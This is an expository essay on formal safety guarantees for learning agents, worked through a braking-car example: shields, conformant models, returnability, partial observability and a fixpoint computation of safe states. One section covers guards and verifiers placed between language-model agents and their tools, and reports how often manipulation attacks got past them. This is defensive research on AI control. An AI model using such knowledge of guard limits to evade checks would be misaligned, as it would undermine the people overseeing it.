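The 0.3% limit is itself a formal claim, and it involves no judgement about any single action. If Krasowski and colleagues' "no formal claims" includes claims about probabilities, it is too broad. However, the statistical claim needs the same kinds of support. Testers have to define a violation before they can count any. They also have to assume that episodes are independent and that conditions stay the same, which is a model, though a much simpler one than a transition function. The calculation has to be valid too, so a tester who discards several failed runs and reports only the first clean run of 1,000 episodes cannot claim the 0.3% limit.

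Uncertainty about the model also turns a hard guarantee into a probabilistic one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 1/100{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 99%. Justifying the value of $\epsilon$ is the difficult part.

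### Harms that do not fit a set of states

A set of states can express requirements that depend on the past, such as a customer having agreed to a payment, if each state includes the relevant history.

Other requirements compare several trajectories. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for them in their proposal. Confidentiality, for example, requires that an outsider see the same behaviour whatever the secret is, which cannot be checked from a single trajectory. A safety function defined on the state of only one copy of the system cannot handle this, but a verifier sometimes can, by treating two copies as one larger system whose state is the pair of their states.

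The most serious cases are harms that nobody knows how to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the substitute. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) notes that programmers can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, they would need a description of every way other systems can fail. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, describes the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against a specified class of attackers.

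This objection restricts where guarantees are available, but any guarantee still needs a definition of safety. For example, a panel of judges could label each test episode as harmful or harmless, which would allow a statistical limit on how often the panel objects, but the panel's verdict would then be the definition. That verdict would also come after the episode, too late to approve any action in it.

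A guarantee strictly needs a defined condition and a sound way to check it. A guarantee about outcomes also needs a model, but a requirement on the agent's outputs alone does not. For example, an engineer can verify "never choose +1" on any road, but this does not establish whether the car will hit the wall. The state-action form is convenient but not required, since a proof can cover a whole policy and a condition can apply to histories or pairs of runs. It is most useful for an agent that has to be safe while it learns.

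### A general proposal and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three components: a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model or puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the braking car, the specification is $S_s$, the world model is the transition function, and the verifier is the check behind $\varphi$.

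They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound limit on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. Standardized tests are at level 2, and only levels 8 to 10 give what they call strong guarantees. World models range from no model, to learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics.

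One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. A second is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. A third is that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker, because a person can't audit a model inside a neural network and a verifier can't use it.

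Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticizes the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

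The first complaint does not apply to checks on actions. Omohundro answers that a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world need only check a proof supplied with each proposed action, however large the network is. A shield avoids the same difficulty because evaluating $\varphi$ does not require examining the policy.

The second complaint is harder to answer. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also monitor the running system and switch to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open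 a domain.

Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. This objection is fair. Moving the problem to the model helps with the car, because an engineer can measure how well the brakes work, but nobody can yet measure the effects of a conversation that way. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is a way to find out that it is wrong, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

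### Formal checks on language-model agents

Tool calls are easier to check than conversation because each call is a discrete action that software can intercept. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. When the agent proposes a call, a guard program evaluates the rules against the current records and the earlier calls. One rule requires that the order belong to the customer, and another requires that the customer have confirmed this exact exchange. If information is missing, the guard blocks the call. A note claiming that the customer has agreed does not count as evidence. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the guard allows satisfies the rules' formal meaning.

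The guard was tested on 278 simulated tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with 45 rules for 43 tools and five language models of different sizes. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records without the guard and none with it. The proof already implies that the guard would prevent these calls, so its effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with a guard that told them which rule they had broken, a difference that chance could explain. When the guard refused calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop from the rate without the guard.

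The guard has a limited model of consequences. In the customer-service tasks, it checks whether the rules permit a call now but does not predict what the call will lead to. In a second set of tests, attackers tried to manipulate the agents, and each tool had a contract listing its effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade. The guard blocked tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but this version gave the agents no permission to change anything, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Neither version covers harm done by the agent's words. In customer service and travel, attacks that work through the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes, compared with 41.0% without the guard.

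Checking only the next call is less dangerous here than for the car, because an agent with no permitted call can usually make none, just as a stationary car can stay where it is. But checking only the next call is not enough for rules that create duties. One rule in the experiments by He and colleagues requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards, and checking the write alone cannot ensure that. Their agent therefore writes a plan first, and a verifier tries to prove that every way of completing the plan includes the later step. The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify.

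These guarantees depend on the formal rules matching the written policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translating natural language into logic usually produces well-formed formulas but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof may give false assurance. Both research groups drafted their rules with a language model and corrected them by hand, and He and colleagues were still fixing wrongly encoded rules while auditing their results. Enforcing rules about the past also requires a trustworthy record of where information came from, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

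### The parts of a safety claim

A complete safety claim includes the requirement, the model, the starting states, the horizon, the check and where the check is applied. Where the check is applied determines whether the claim covers training and whether it still holds if the policy changes. Leaving out any of these parts can make a claim sound stronger than it is. Each of the systems below could be called "provably safe", but in a different sense.

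| Part of the claim | Braking car with its largest safety function | Drone controller of Wu and colleagues | Guarded agent of Sankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car never hits the wall | The drone hits no obstacle and keeps its angle within a set range | The agent makes no tool call that the formal rules forbid |
| Model | Speed changes by exactly the chosen amount | A known neural network describes the drone's motion | The guard sees accurate records and every call that matters |
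| Starting states | The 24 states that are not dangerous | A chosen region of states | Any records and history |
| Horizon | Unlimited | A fixed number of steps, such as 50 | Every call, without limit |
| Check | $\varphi$ returns 1 only for safe actions | Boxes that contain every reachable state | A decision procedure proved to match the rules |
| Where it sits | Between agent and car, in training and in use | Before use, on the finished controller | Between the language model and its tools |

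## Writing down the safe states and what each action can lead to

An engineer has to write down the requirement and the model before anyone can compute a safety function. Every later proof assumes both are correct, so it cannot reveal a mistake in either. A requirement can leave out something harmful, or forbid so much that the agent can hardly act. The dangerous mistake in a model is to leave out something the real system can do.

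### Unsafe sets and margins

The simplest requirement is a set of states to avoid. Engineers often describe it with a margin function $g$ that is negative in exactly the failure states, so that

$$S_s=\{s \mid g(s)\ge 0\}.$$

For the braking car, $g(d,v)=d$ works if $d$ can go negative when the car hits the wall. The margin measures how far the car is from failure now, not whether it can still avoid failure. The margin is 2 in state (2, 3), where a crash is unavoidable, and 0 in state (0, 0), where the car can stay forever.

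Some failures are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The researchers trained a classifier on camera images labelled as safe or failed and used its output as the margin function. A second learned network predicted what each movement would lead to. The resulting filter cut the failures of an imitation-trained policy by 63.6%.

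This is useful but not a hard guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the two networks. If the classifier does not recognize some kind of spill, the method treats states with that spill as safe.

### Rules about the past

Suppose a warning light can come on after any step, and the car must then stop within two steps. The pair (d, v) does not record whether a warning is pending, so no set of such pairs can express the rule. The engineer therefore adds a third component, m, the number of steps left to stop, which is blank when no warning is pending. It becomes 2 when a warning arrives while the car is moving, falls by 1 with each step, and goes blank as soon as the car stops. Further warnings during the countdown do not change m. The rule is now to avoid the set of states with m = 0.

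For example, the car reaches (3, 2) just as a warning arrives, so m = 2. If it brakes twice, it moves to (2, 1) with m = 1 and then to (2, 0), which obeys the rule. If it holds its speed at (2, 1) instead, it moves to (1, 1) with m = 0, which violates the rule. Without the warning, holding speed at (2, 1) would have been safe.

The stopping rule also acts as a speed limit of 2, which its author may not have intended. A car at speed 3 can slow only to 1 in two steps. Since a warning can follow any step, a sound function cannot verify any action that leaves the car at speed 3, however far away the wall is.

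The same method works for any rule that a finite memory can track. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. The stopping rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{warning}\rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\ \text{stopped}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ means "at some point within the next two steps". Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard procedure. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the sequence step by step, and combines its state with the state of the model. The combined model has at least one unsafe state that indicates a violation, so the definitions of $S_s$ and $\varphi$ apply unchanged.

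However, the countdown enlarges the state space. It has four values, so the car's 28 states become up to 112, and a second countdown of the same kind would raise the maximum to 448.

Translating real rules into formulas also takes a lot of work. Krasowski wrote the collision-avoidance rules for ships in temporal logic and tested them on about 500 encounters from recorded traffic. Most of the ships complied, which is some evidence that the formulas match the rules as sailors understand them.

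### Goals without a deadline

The stopping rule is a safety property in the technical sense, which means that a finite sequence of steps is enough to show any violation. "The car eventually parks at the wall" is a liveness property, which no finite sequence of steps can violate. A car that has stood at (6, 0) for a thousand steps has not broken the parking requirement, because it may still set off. A safety function cannot enforce a liveness property by keeping the agent out of unsafe states, because no state marks the violation.

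Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety property. If the car has to park within five steps of leaving (6, 0), the engineer adds a step counter to the state and marks a missed deadline as unsafe. But a tight deadline leaves little for the agent to learn. Here, only the speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 get the car there in time, so only one action is safe at each step. With a four-step deadline, the starting state is dangerous.

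Another option is to keep the goal attainable and rely on the agent to pursue it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its destination before its battery runs out. A shield can block actions that would make arrival impossible. If the agent also keeps occasionally trying every permitted action, as an ε-greedy learner does, it will eventually arrive, though this can take a long time. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields under which the agent reaches its goal with probability one, but with no limit on the number of steps.

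### Being able to return

An engineer who cannot list every kind of harm may still be able to require that the agent never does anything irreversible. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) develops this idea. Many exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back.

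Their rule starts from a home state $s_0$. The agent explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0)\ge\delta.$$

The probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rules out some safe policies.

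They tested the method in a simulated survey of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where a rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. A rover exploring without the safety rule soon got stuck in a crater. Measured by the reduction in uncertainty about terrain height, a rover using the rule learned more than twice as much as the one without it when δ = 0.98, and about eleven times as much when δ = 0.70. The rule helped exploration here because a rover stuck in a crater can learn little more about the terrain.

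Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that sets of safe states or state-action pairs cannot define safety. In their counterexample, two policies use the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a risky action and is certain to end in a trap. The argument only works for levels below 1. If the model is known and return must be certain, a policy is safe exactly when it never leaves the set of states from which return is certain.

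The choice of home matters more. The braking car has no reverse gear, so if it must always be able to return to (6, 0), it can never move. If it only has to be able to return to a standstill anywhere on the road, the rule permits exactly the 24 states that are not dangerous. Similarly, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) only visits states from which the agent can get back to the set it already considered safe.

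Returnability also misses harms that don't prevent a return. A household robot can break a vase and still drive back to its charger. In an earlier version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel recommend a user-specified safe set when an expert can write one down. For a helicopter, experienced pilots can give ranges of position, speed and tilt within which it would land safely if someone switched off the controls. An engineer can require both returnability and staying within a user-specified safe set.

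### Collisions that others cause

Suppose the braking car is standing at (4, 0) and another car hits it from behind. No action available to the braking car would have prevented this. If every collision counts as unsafe and other drivers can do anything, a sound function may have to return 0 everywhere.

Passive safety solves this by including a collision in the unsafe set only if the agent's vehicle is moving when it happens, so the vehicle is safe if it can always stop before a collision. Under legal safety, a collision counts only if the agent broke a traffic rule. The engineer can write the traffic rules into the safety requirement and assume in the model that other drivers act legally.

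In Krasowski's study of urban driving, verifying that the car could safely cross intersections significantly reduced how often it reached its destination. Krasowski attributes the drop to a specification that ignored right of way, so the car had to allow for traffic that should have yielded. In a later study of ships, the agent followed the formal collision-avoidance rules and switched to an emergency controller when another ship broke them.

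Legal safety establishes that the agent will not be at fault in a collision, but the number of collisions still depends on how often others break the rules. A legally safe car can therefore have many accidents among careless drivers.

### What each action can lead to

The model has to give the set of possible next states for every state and action. Probabilities help the agent decide which action is best, but a hard guarantee depends only on what is possible. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore use two models. The agent learns in an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities $P$, while the check uses a worst-case function $P^{\#}$ that returns a set of states. They require

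$$\{s' \mid P(s'\mid s,a)>0\}\subseteq P^{\#}(s,a).$$

In other words, $P^{\#}$ over-approximates the possible next states. (For continuous states, the left-hand side is the support of the distribution.)

Suppose that the real car can slip one extra cell whenever it moves, but the engineer's model leaves this out. At (3, 2), the safety function from the earlier sections returns 1 for holding speed, because the model predicts (1, 2). On the real road the possible next states are

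$$\{(1,2),\,(0,2)\}.$$

If the car slips, it arrives in (0, 2). Even the hardest braking leaves it at speed 1 with no free cells, so every action crashes the car.

Even if the car avoids a slip on that move, it is not safe. At (1, 2), braking moves it forward one cell to the wall, and a slip while braking makes it crash. If each move has a 1% chance of a slip, holding speed at (3, 2) therefore leads to a crash with probability $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, even though the safety function had verified every action on the way. Braking at (3, 2) would have been safe, because it leads to (2, 1) or (1, 1), and the car can stop in either state without moving again.

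The proof of Proposition 1 is still correct, but it uses a model of the car that leaves out the slip. The next section computes the safety function for a model that includes it.

To prevent this failure, the engineer has to include the slip in the model but does not need to know how often it occurs. The shields in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* likewise need a model whose graph correctly shows which states can follow each state. If the graph is wrong, the agent may violate the requirement.

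Replacing several possible models with their average can be just as misleading. Suppose a door is either always locked or always open, each with probability one half, and the agent has to get back through it. In the average model, each attempt works half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being trapped. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize earlier methods, including that of Hans and colleagues, for relying on a best estimate in this way. In their Mars simulation, a safety rule applied to the average model did as badly as no rule, even at δ = 0.98.

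A single return policy must also work for every model that the agent cannot yet rule out. If two maps are possible and each has a different way back, the agent can be certain that a way back exists without knowing which one to take.

### Bounded and unbounded disturbances

For larger systems, engineers usually write the possible next states with a disturbance $w$ from a known set $W$:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t),\qquad w_t\in W.$$

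The slipping car fits this form. While it moves, the new distance is $d'=d-v'-w$, where $v'$ is the new speed and $w$ is 0 or 1. The disturbance $w$ can represent real randomness, such as gusts of wind, or something the engineer doesn't know exactly, such as the vehicle's mass. In both cases, the safety check uses the worst value in $W$.

The set has to be bounded in a way that keeps the agent safe. If the extra distance were Gaussian noise, any distance would be possible, however unlikely. Any move could then take the car into the wall, so a sound function could not verify any action that moves the car. Krasowski therefore writes that only probabilistic guarantees are possible when the disturbances follow an unbounded distribution.

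An engineer can cut the noise off at, say, five standard deviations and prove a hard guarantee for slips within that bound. With Gaussian noise, a slip exceeds the bound about once in 3.5 million moves, so the chance of at least one such slip in a million independent moves is about 25%. Not every such slip would cause a crash, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

No real car slips an infinite distance, so the unbounded tail comes from the choice of distribution. The data constrain the tail least, because extreme slips are rare. A bound from physics, such as the lowest friction tyres can have on ice, therefore supports a hard guarantee better than a bound taken from a fitted curve.

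### Why a simpler model will do

The model can be much simpler than the real system if it over-approximates it, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. If no behaviour in the model is unsafe, then no real behaviour is unsafe either. For example, whether the car slips may depend on its tyres, the temperature and the state of the road. The model can ignore these and allow a slip on every move, as long as the real car never slips more than one cell.

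In Krasowski's traffic example, an engineer may have only a few recordings from which to model every car on the road. The engineer can model each car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within generous limits. This model is crude, but it can cover the movements of all the cars. Engineers can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the location of the destination.

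If a conformant model also allows outcomes that can't occur, the safety function blocks more safe actions. For a car that slips by at most one cell, a model that allows slips of two cells would still be conformant, but the car would have to brake earlier than necessary.

The model that is most accurate on average may not be conformant. If the car slips on 1% of its moves, a model without slips predicts the other 99% exactly but omits an outcome that can happen. A model that allows both outcomes doesn't predict which one will occur, but it can support a guarantee, which the first model can't.

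### Comparing the model with recordings

Engineers test a model's conformance by comparing it with the system's recorded behaviour. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three increasingly strict standards of agreement between a model and a system.

| Standard | What the model must be able to produce | What carries over to the real system |
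|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every real output, taking each time step separately | Outputs that are out of reach in the model are out of reach in reality |
| Trace conformance | Every real sequence of outputs | Rules about sequences of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Every real sequence of states together with its outputs | Rules about states as well |

The difference matters for a safety function. Suppose that in a model, the car may slip one cell on its first move and always slips one cell on its second. If the car leaves (6, 0) and travels at speed 1, the model puts it at distance 5 or 4 after one move and at 3 or 2 after two. A recording shows a real car at 5 and then at 2. Both distances are in the predicted sets, so the recording passes the reachset test. But the car slipped two cells on its second move, which the model never allows.

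A safety function checks one action at a time from the agent's current state, so it is natural to test the model one step at a time too. For each recorded state, action and next state, the next state must be in the set the model predicts for that state and action. Lützow and colleagues test simulation conformance this way, which requires measurements of the full state.

A single recorded slip shows that a model without slips is wrong, but recordings without one cannot prove the model right, just as crash-free tests cannot prove a policy safe. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that engineers can check whether a model conforms to the given samples but cannot prove that it conforms in general. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) uses software to search for inputs that make the model and the real system behave differently.

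Statistical methods can bound the probability that a new run falls outside a model fitted to recordings. Lützow and colleagues keep the engineer's basic model and add the smallest disturbance sets that account for every recording. For a pendulum with five adjustable set sizes and 500 recorded runs, the enlarged model covers a new run with probability at least 95%, with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

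These guarantees are probabilistic, so up to one new run in twenty may contain something outside the model. They also assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which may stop being true as a learning agent changes how it drives. A later section covers models that the agent improves as it learns.

Recordings can also become outdated. In a car's brake system, for example, a new supplier part or a software update can invalidate an old model. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) studied such a system on a test bench. They first enlarged the disturbance sets as a precaution, then recalibrated them with new measurements. They also proved that separately tested conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. With three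 parts in four variants each, engineers can therefore analyse 12 part variants instead of 64 complete systems. For a car already on the road, monitors that compare each movement with the model can detect some errors in time, as the section on continuous systems explains.

### When the agent cannot see its exact state

So far, the safety function has received the true state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent observes its state with bounded precision, and the check can account for a known error bound. Suppose the car's speed reading is exact, but its distance reading may be off by one cell. A reading of (3, 2) means the true state is (2, 2), (3, 2) or (4, 2). Leaving slips aside, holding speed is safe in (3, 2) and (4, 2), but from (2, 2) it leads to the unsafe state (0, 2). The car therefore has to brake, which is safe in all three states.

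The uncertainty can also keep the car from finishing its task. Once stopped, the car is allowed to creep forward only if the reading is 2 or more, since 2 is the lowest reading that guarantees at least one free cell. If it uses only the latest reading, it could stop two cells short of the wall and stay there.

Finding an action that is safe in every state the agent might be in is not always possible. Imagine a drone that is flying towards a pole too fast to stop and cannot tell whether the pole is slightly to its left or to its right. Each case has a safe action, but no action is safe in both. The condition on $\varphi$ therefore has to apply to sets of states. If $B$ is the set of states consistent with everything the agent has observed, then

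$$\varphi(B,a)=1\ \text{ only if }\ B\subseteq S_s \text{ and every possible next set } B' \text{ has a verified action.}$$

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only partial information about its state. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for POMDPs is hard and in some cases undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance. A hard guarantee is easier in one respect, because it depends only on which states are in the set $B$, not on how likely each one is. A finite system has finitely many such sets, so the problem is solvable in principle, but the car's 28 states have about 268 million non-empty subsets. Practical methods therefore use shields that leave out some safe actions, and Könighofer and colleagues report that these work for non-trivial examples.

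All of this requires the true state to be in $B$. If a camera system mistakes a wall for open road, the shield places the car in the wrong set and cannot correct the error. Perception therefore needs its own assurance, which is usually statistical for learned vision systems. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a method that calibrates a predictor on labelled examples so that its output sets contain the truth with a chosen probability. The resulting shield needs no precise model of the perception system's errors. In a case study, it made unsafe states less likely than shields that assumed perfect perception did. It guarantees that, after a permitted action, there is very likely a way to stay safe with a stated probability for a limited number of steps.

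*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from a shield for known states and computes the probability that this shield would allow an action, given what the agent has observed. If the car has a 95% chance of being in (3, 2) and a 5% chance of being in (2, 2), the probability that the shield would allow holding speed is 95%. If the designer accepts any probability above 90%, the car may hold its speed, with a 5% chance that a crash would then be unavoidable.

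## Computing the safety function when the states can be listed

When a model has finitely many states, a short program can compute the largest safety function exactly. It starts with the set of safe states and removes any state where no action guarantees that the agent stays in the set. It repeats this until no more states need to be removed, then marks as verified every action that cannot lead out of the remaining set. For the braking car, the calculation can be done by hand.

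### The environment as an opponent

The first step is to drop the probabilities, which Könighofer and colleagues do by turning the MDP into a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states that action can lead to. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. In their example, a drone flies over a grid in a southwest wind that can push it off course. From one cell beside a building, the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The cell is therefore dangerous, however rarely the wind blows that hard.

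For a hard guarantee, random effects such as wind can be treated as an opponent's choices without changing which policies count as safe. Every violation happens after a finite number of steps, and if each of those steps has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence. A policy therefore has zero probability of violating the requirement exactly when no choices by the opponent can make it do so. This equivalence does not hold for goals without a deadline. For example, a door that opens with probability one half on each attempt will eventually open with probability one, but an opponent could keep it shut forever.

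However, a shield computed this way may block most actions, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* points out. A later section covers what changes when the designer accepts some risk.

### Removing states until nothing changes

Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of possible next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The calculation starts with $W_0=S_s$ and repeats

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k \mid \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\}.$$

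As a program:

```
W = S_s
repeat
    R = all states s in W such that, for every action a,
        some possible next state of (s, a) is outside W
    W = W without R
until R is empty

phi(s, a) = 1 if s is in W and all possible next states
            of (s, a) are in W, and 0 otherwise
```

The program always ends. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so $n$ safe states need at most $n+1$ rounds.

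The final set $W$ is control invariant. The last round removed nothing, so every state in $W$ has an action whose possible next states are all in $W$.

The final set is also the largest control invariant set inside $S_s$. Let $C$ be any control invariant set inside $S_s$. Then $C$ is contained in $W_0$. If $C$ is contained in $W_k$, each state of $C$ has an action that stays in $C$, and therefore in $W_k$, so the next round keeps that state. By induction, no round removes a state of $C$. The final set therefore contains every such $C$, and $\varphi$ returns 1 for exactly the safe actions.

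This set is the winning region of the game. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) also describes it as a greatest fixpoint, the largest set that the removal step leaves unchanged.

After $k$ rounds, $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of staying safe for $k$ more steps. Xiong and colleagues' backward calculation computes the same sets for episodes of fixed length. Stopping the program early is therefore unsafe. After one round, the car's set still contains (2, 3), because braking there postpones the crash by one step. A function based on that set would return 1 for accelerating at (5, 2), which takes the car to (2, 3) and then into the wall.

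### The car with and without slips

In the model without slips, the first round removes the three states in which the car hits the wall immediately even if it brakes. The second round removes (2, 3), because braking there leads to (0, 2), which the first round removed. If the car can slip one extra cell whenever it moves, each round removes more states.

| Round | Removed without slips | States left | Removed with slips | States left |
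|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 28 | | 28 |
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | 25 | (0, 2), (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) | 23 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 24 | (3, 3), (4, 3) | 21 |
| 3 | none | 24 | none | 21 |

Without slips, the remaining states are those with

$$d\ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the braking distance. A car that brakes from speed $v$ covers $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0. For speeds 0 to 3, it needs 0, 0, 1 and 3 free cells.

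With slips, each of the $v-1$ moves the car makes while braking can add one cell, so the minimum distances become 0, 0, 2 and 5. This makes the state (4, 3) unsafe, even though the car crashes from there only if it slips twice in a row while braking, first to (1, 2) and then into the wall. If 1% of moves slip, that happens once in 10,000 attempts, but the state still counts as unsafe because an opponent who controlled the slips would choose both.

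At (3, 2), the two models disagree about holding speed:

| Action at (3, 2) | Next state without slips | $\varphi$ | Possible next states with slips | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (brake) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |
| 0 (hold speed) | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2), (0, 2) | 0 |
| +1 (accelerate) | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3), crash | 0 |

Slips reduce the number of verified state-action pairs from 54 to 42. No verified action leads to speed 3 any more, because the car would need nine free cells, four for the move and five to brake afterwards, and the road has only six.

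The engineer can store $W$ instead of a value of $\varphi$ for every state-action pair, and then check whether the possible next states are in $W$, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their benchmarks. For the car, $W$ can be stored as four minimum distances.

### From written rules to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, brought this computation to reinforcement learning, with requirements written in temporal logic. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out and, if the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent learns to keep energy use low within these rules, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

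As with the car's stopping rule, software turns the rules into a safety automaton. A second automaton describes how the water level can change. Each state of the game pairs one state from each automaton, so it records both how long the valve has kept its setting and what the tank can do next. The game has 602 states. The program computes the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that lead into that region whatever the agent observes next.

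The resulting shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the rules. It does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which six litres may flow in and none flow out. This would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, the highest the automaton accepts. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once the valve closes, the tank may lose three litres before the valve can open again.

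Alshiekh and colleagues required a shield to be correct and to interfere minimally. A shield is correct if every sequence of events that the agent, shield and environment can produce together obeys the rules, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. It interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when allowing that action could make a violation unavoidable.

The proof of minimal interference shows that every blocked action could be unsafe in some environment that fits the model. If the agent took a blocked action, the opponent could force a violation in finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the model allows. In an MDP where all the outcomes that the model allows are equally likely, the action would therefore give a violation a positive probability, whatever the agent did next. This MDP fits the model and everything the agent has seen so far, so it might be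 the real environment, and the shield has to block the action. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model.

If the tank does something that the model rules out, such as losing water through a leak, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield permits every action. This is logical because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but few engineers would want it in a real plant. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

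The computation times that Alshiekh and colleagues report for their shields are all about two seconds or less on a desktop computer. One of these shields was for a simulated car driving around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It was quick to compute because it uses only a rough description of the car's position, which is the side on which the car is within 60 pixels of a wall.

### Supervisory control

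Control engineers had worked on much the same problem thirty years earlier. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), modelled a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. The engineer specifies the acceptable sequences, called the legal language. A language is controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot prevent can lead out of it. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the legal one.

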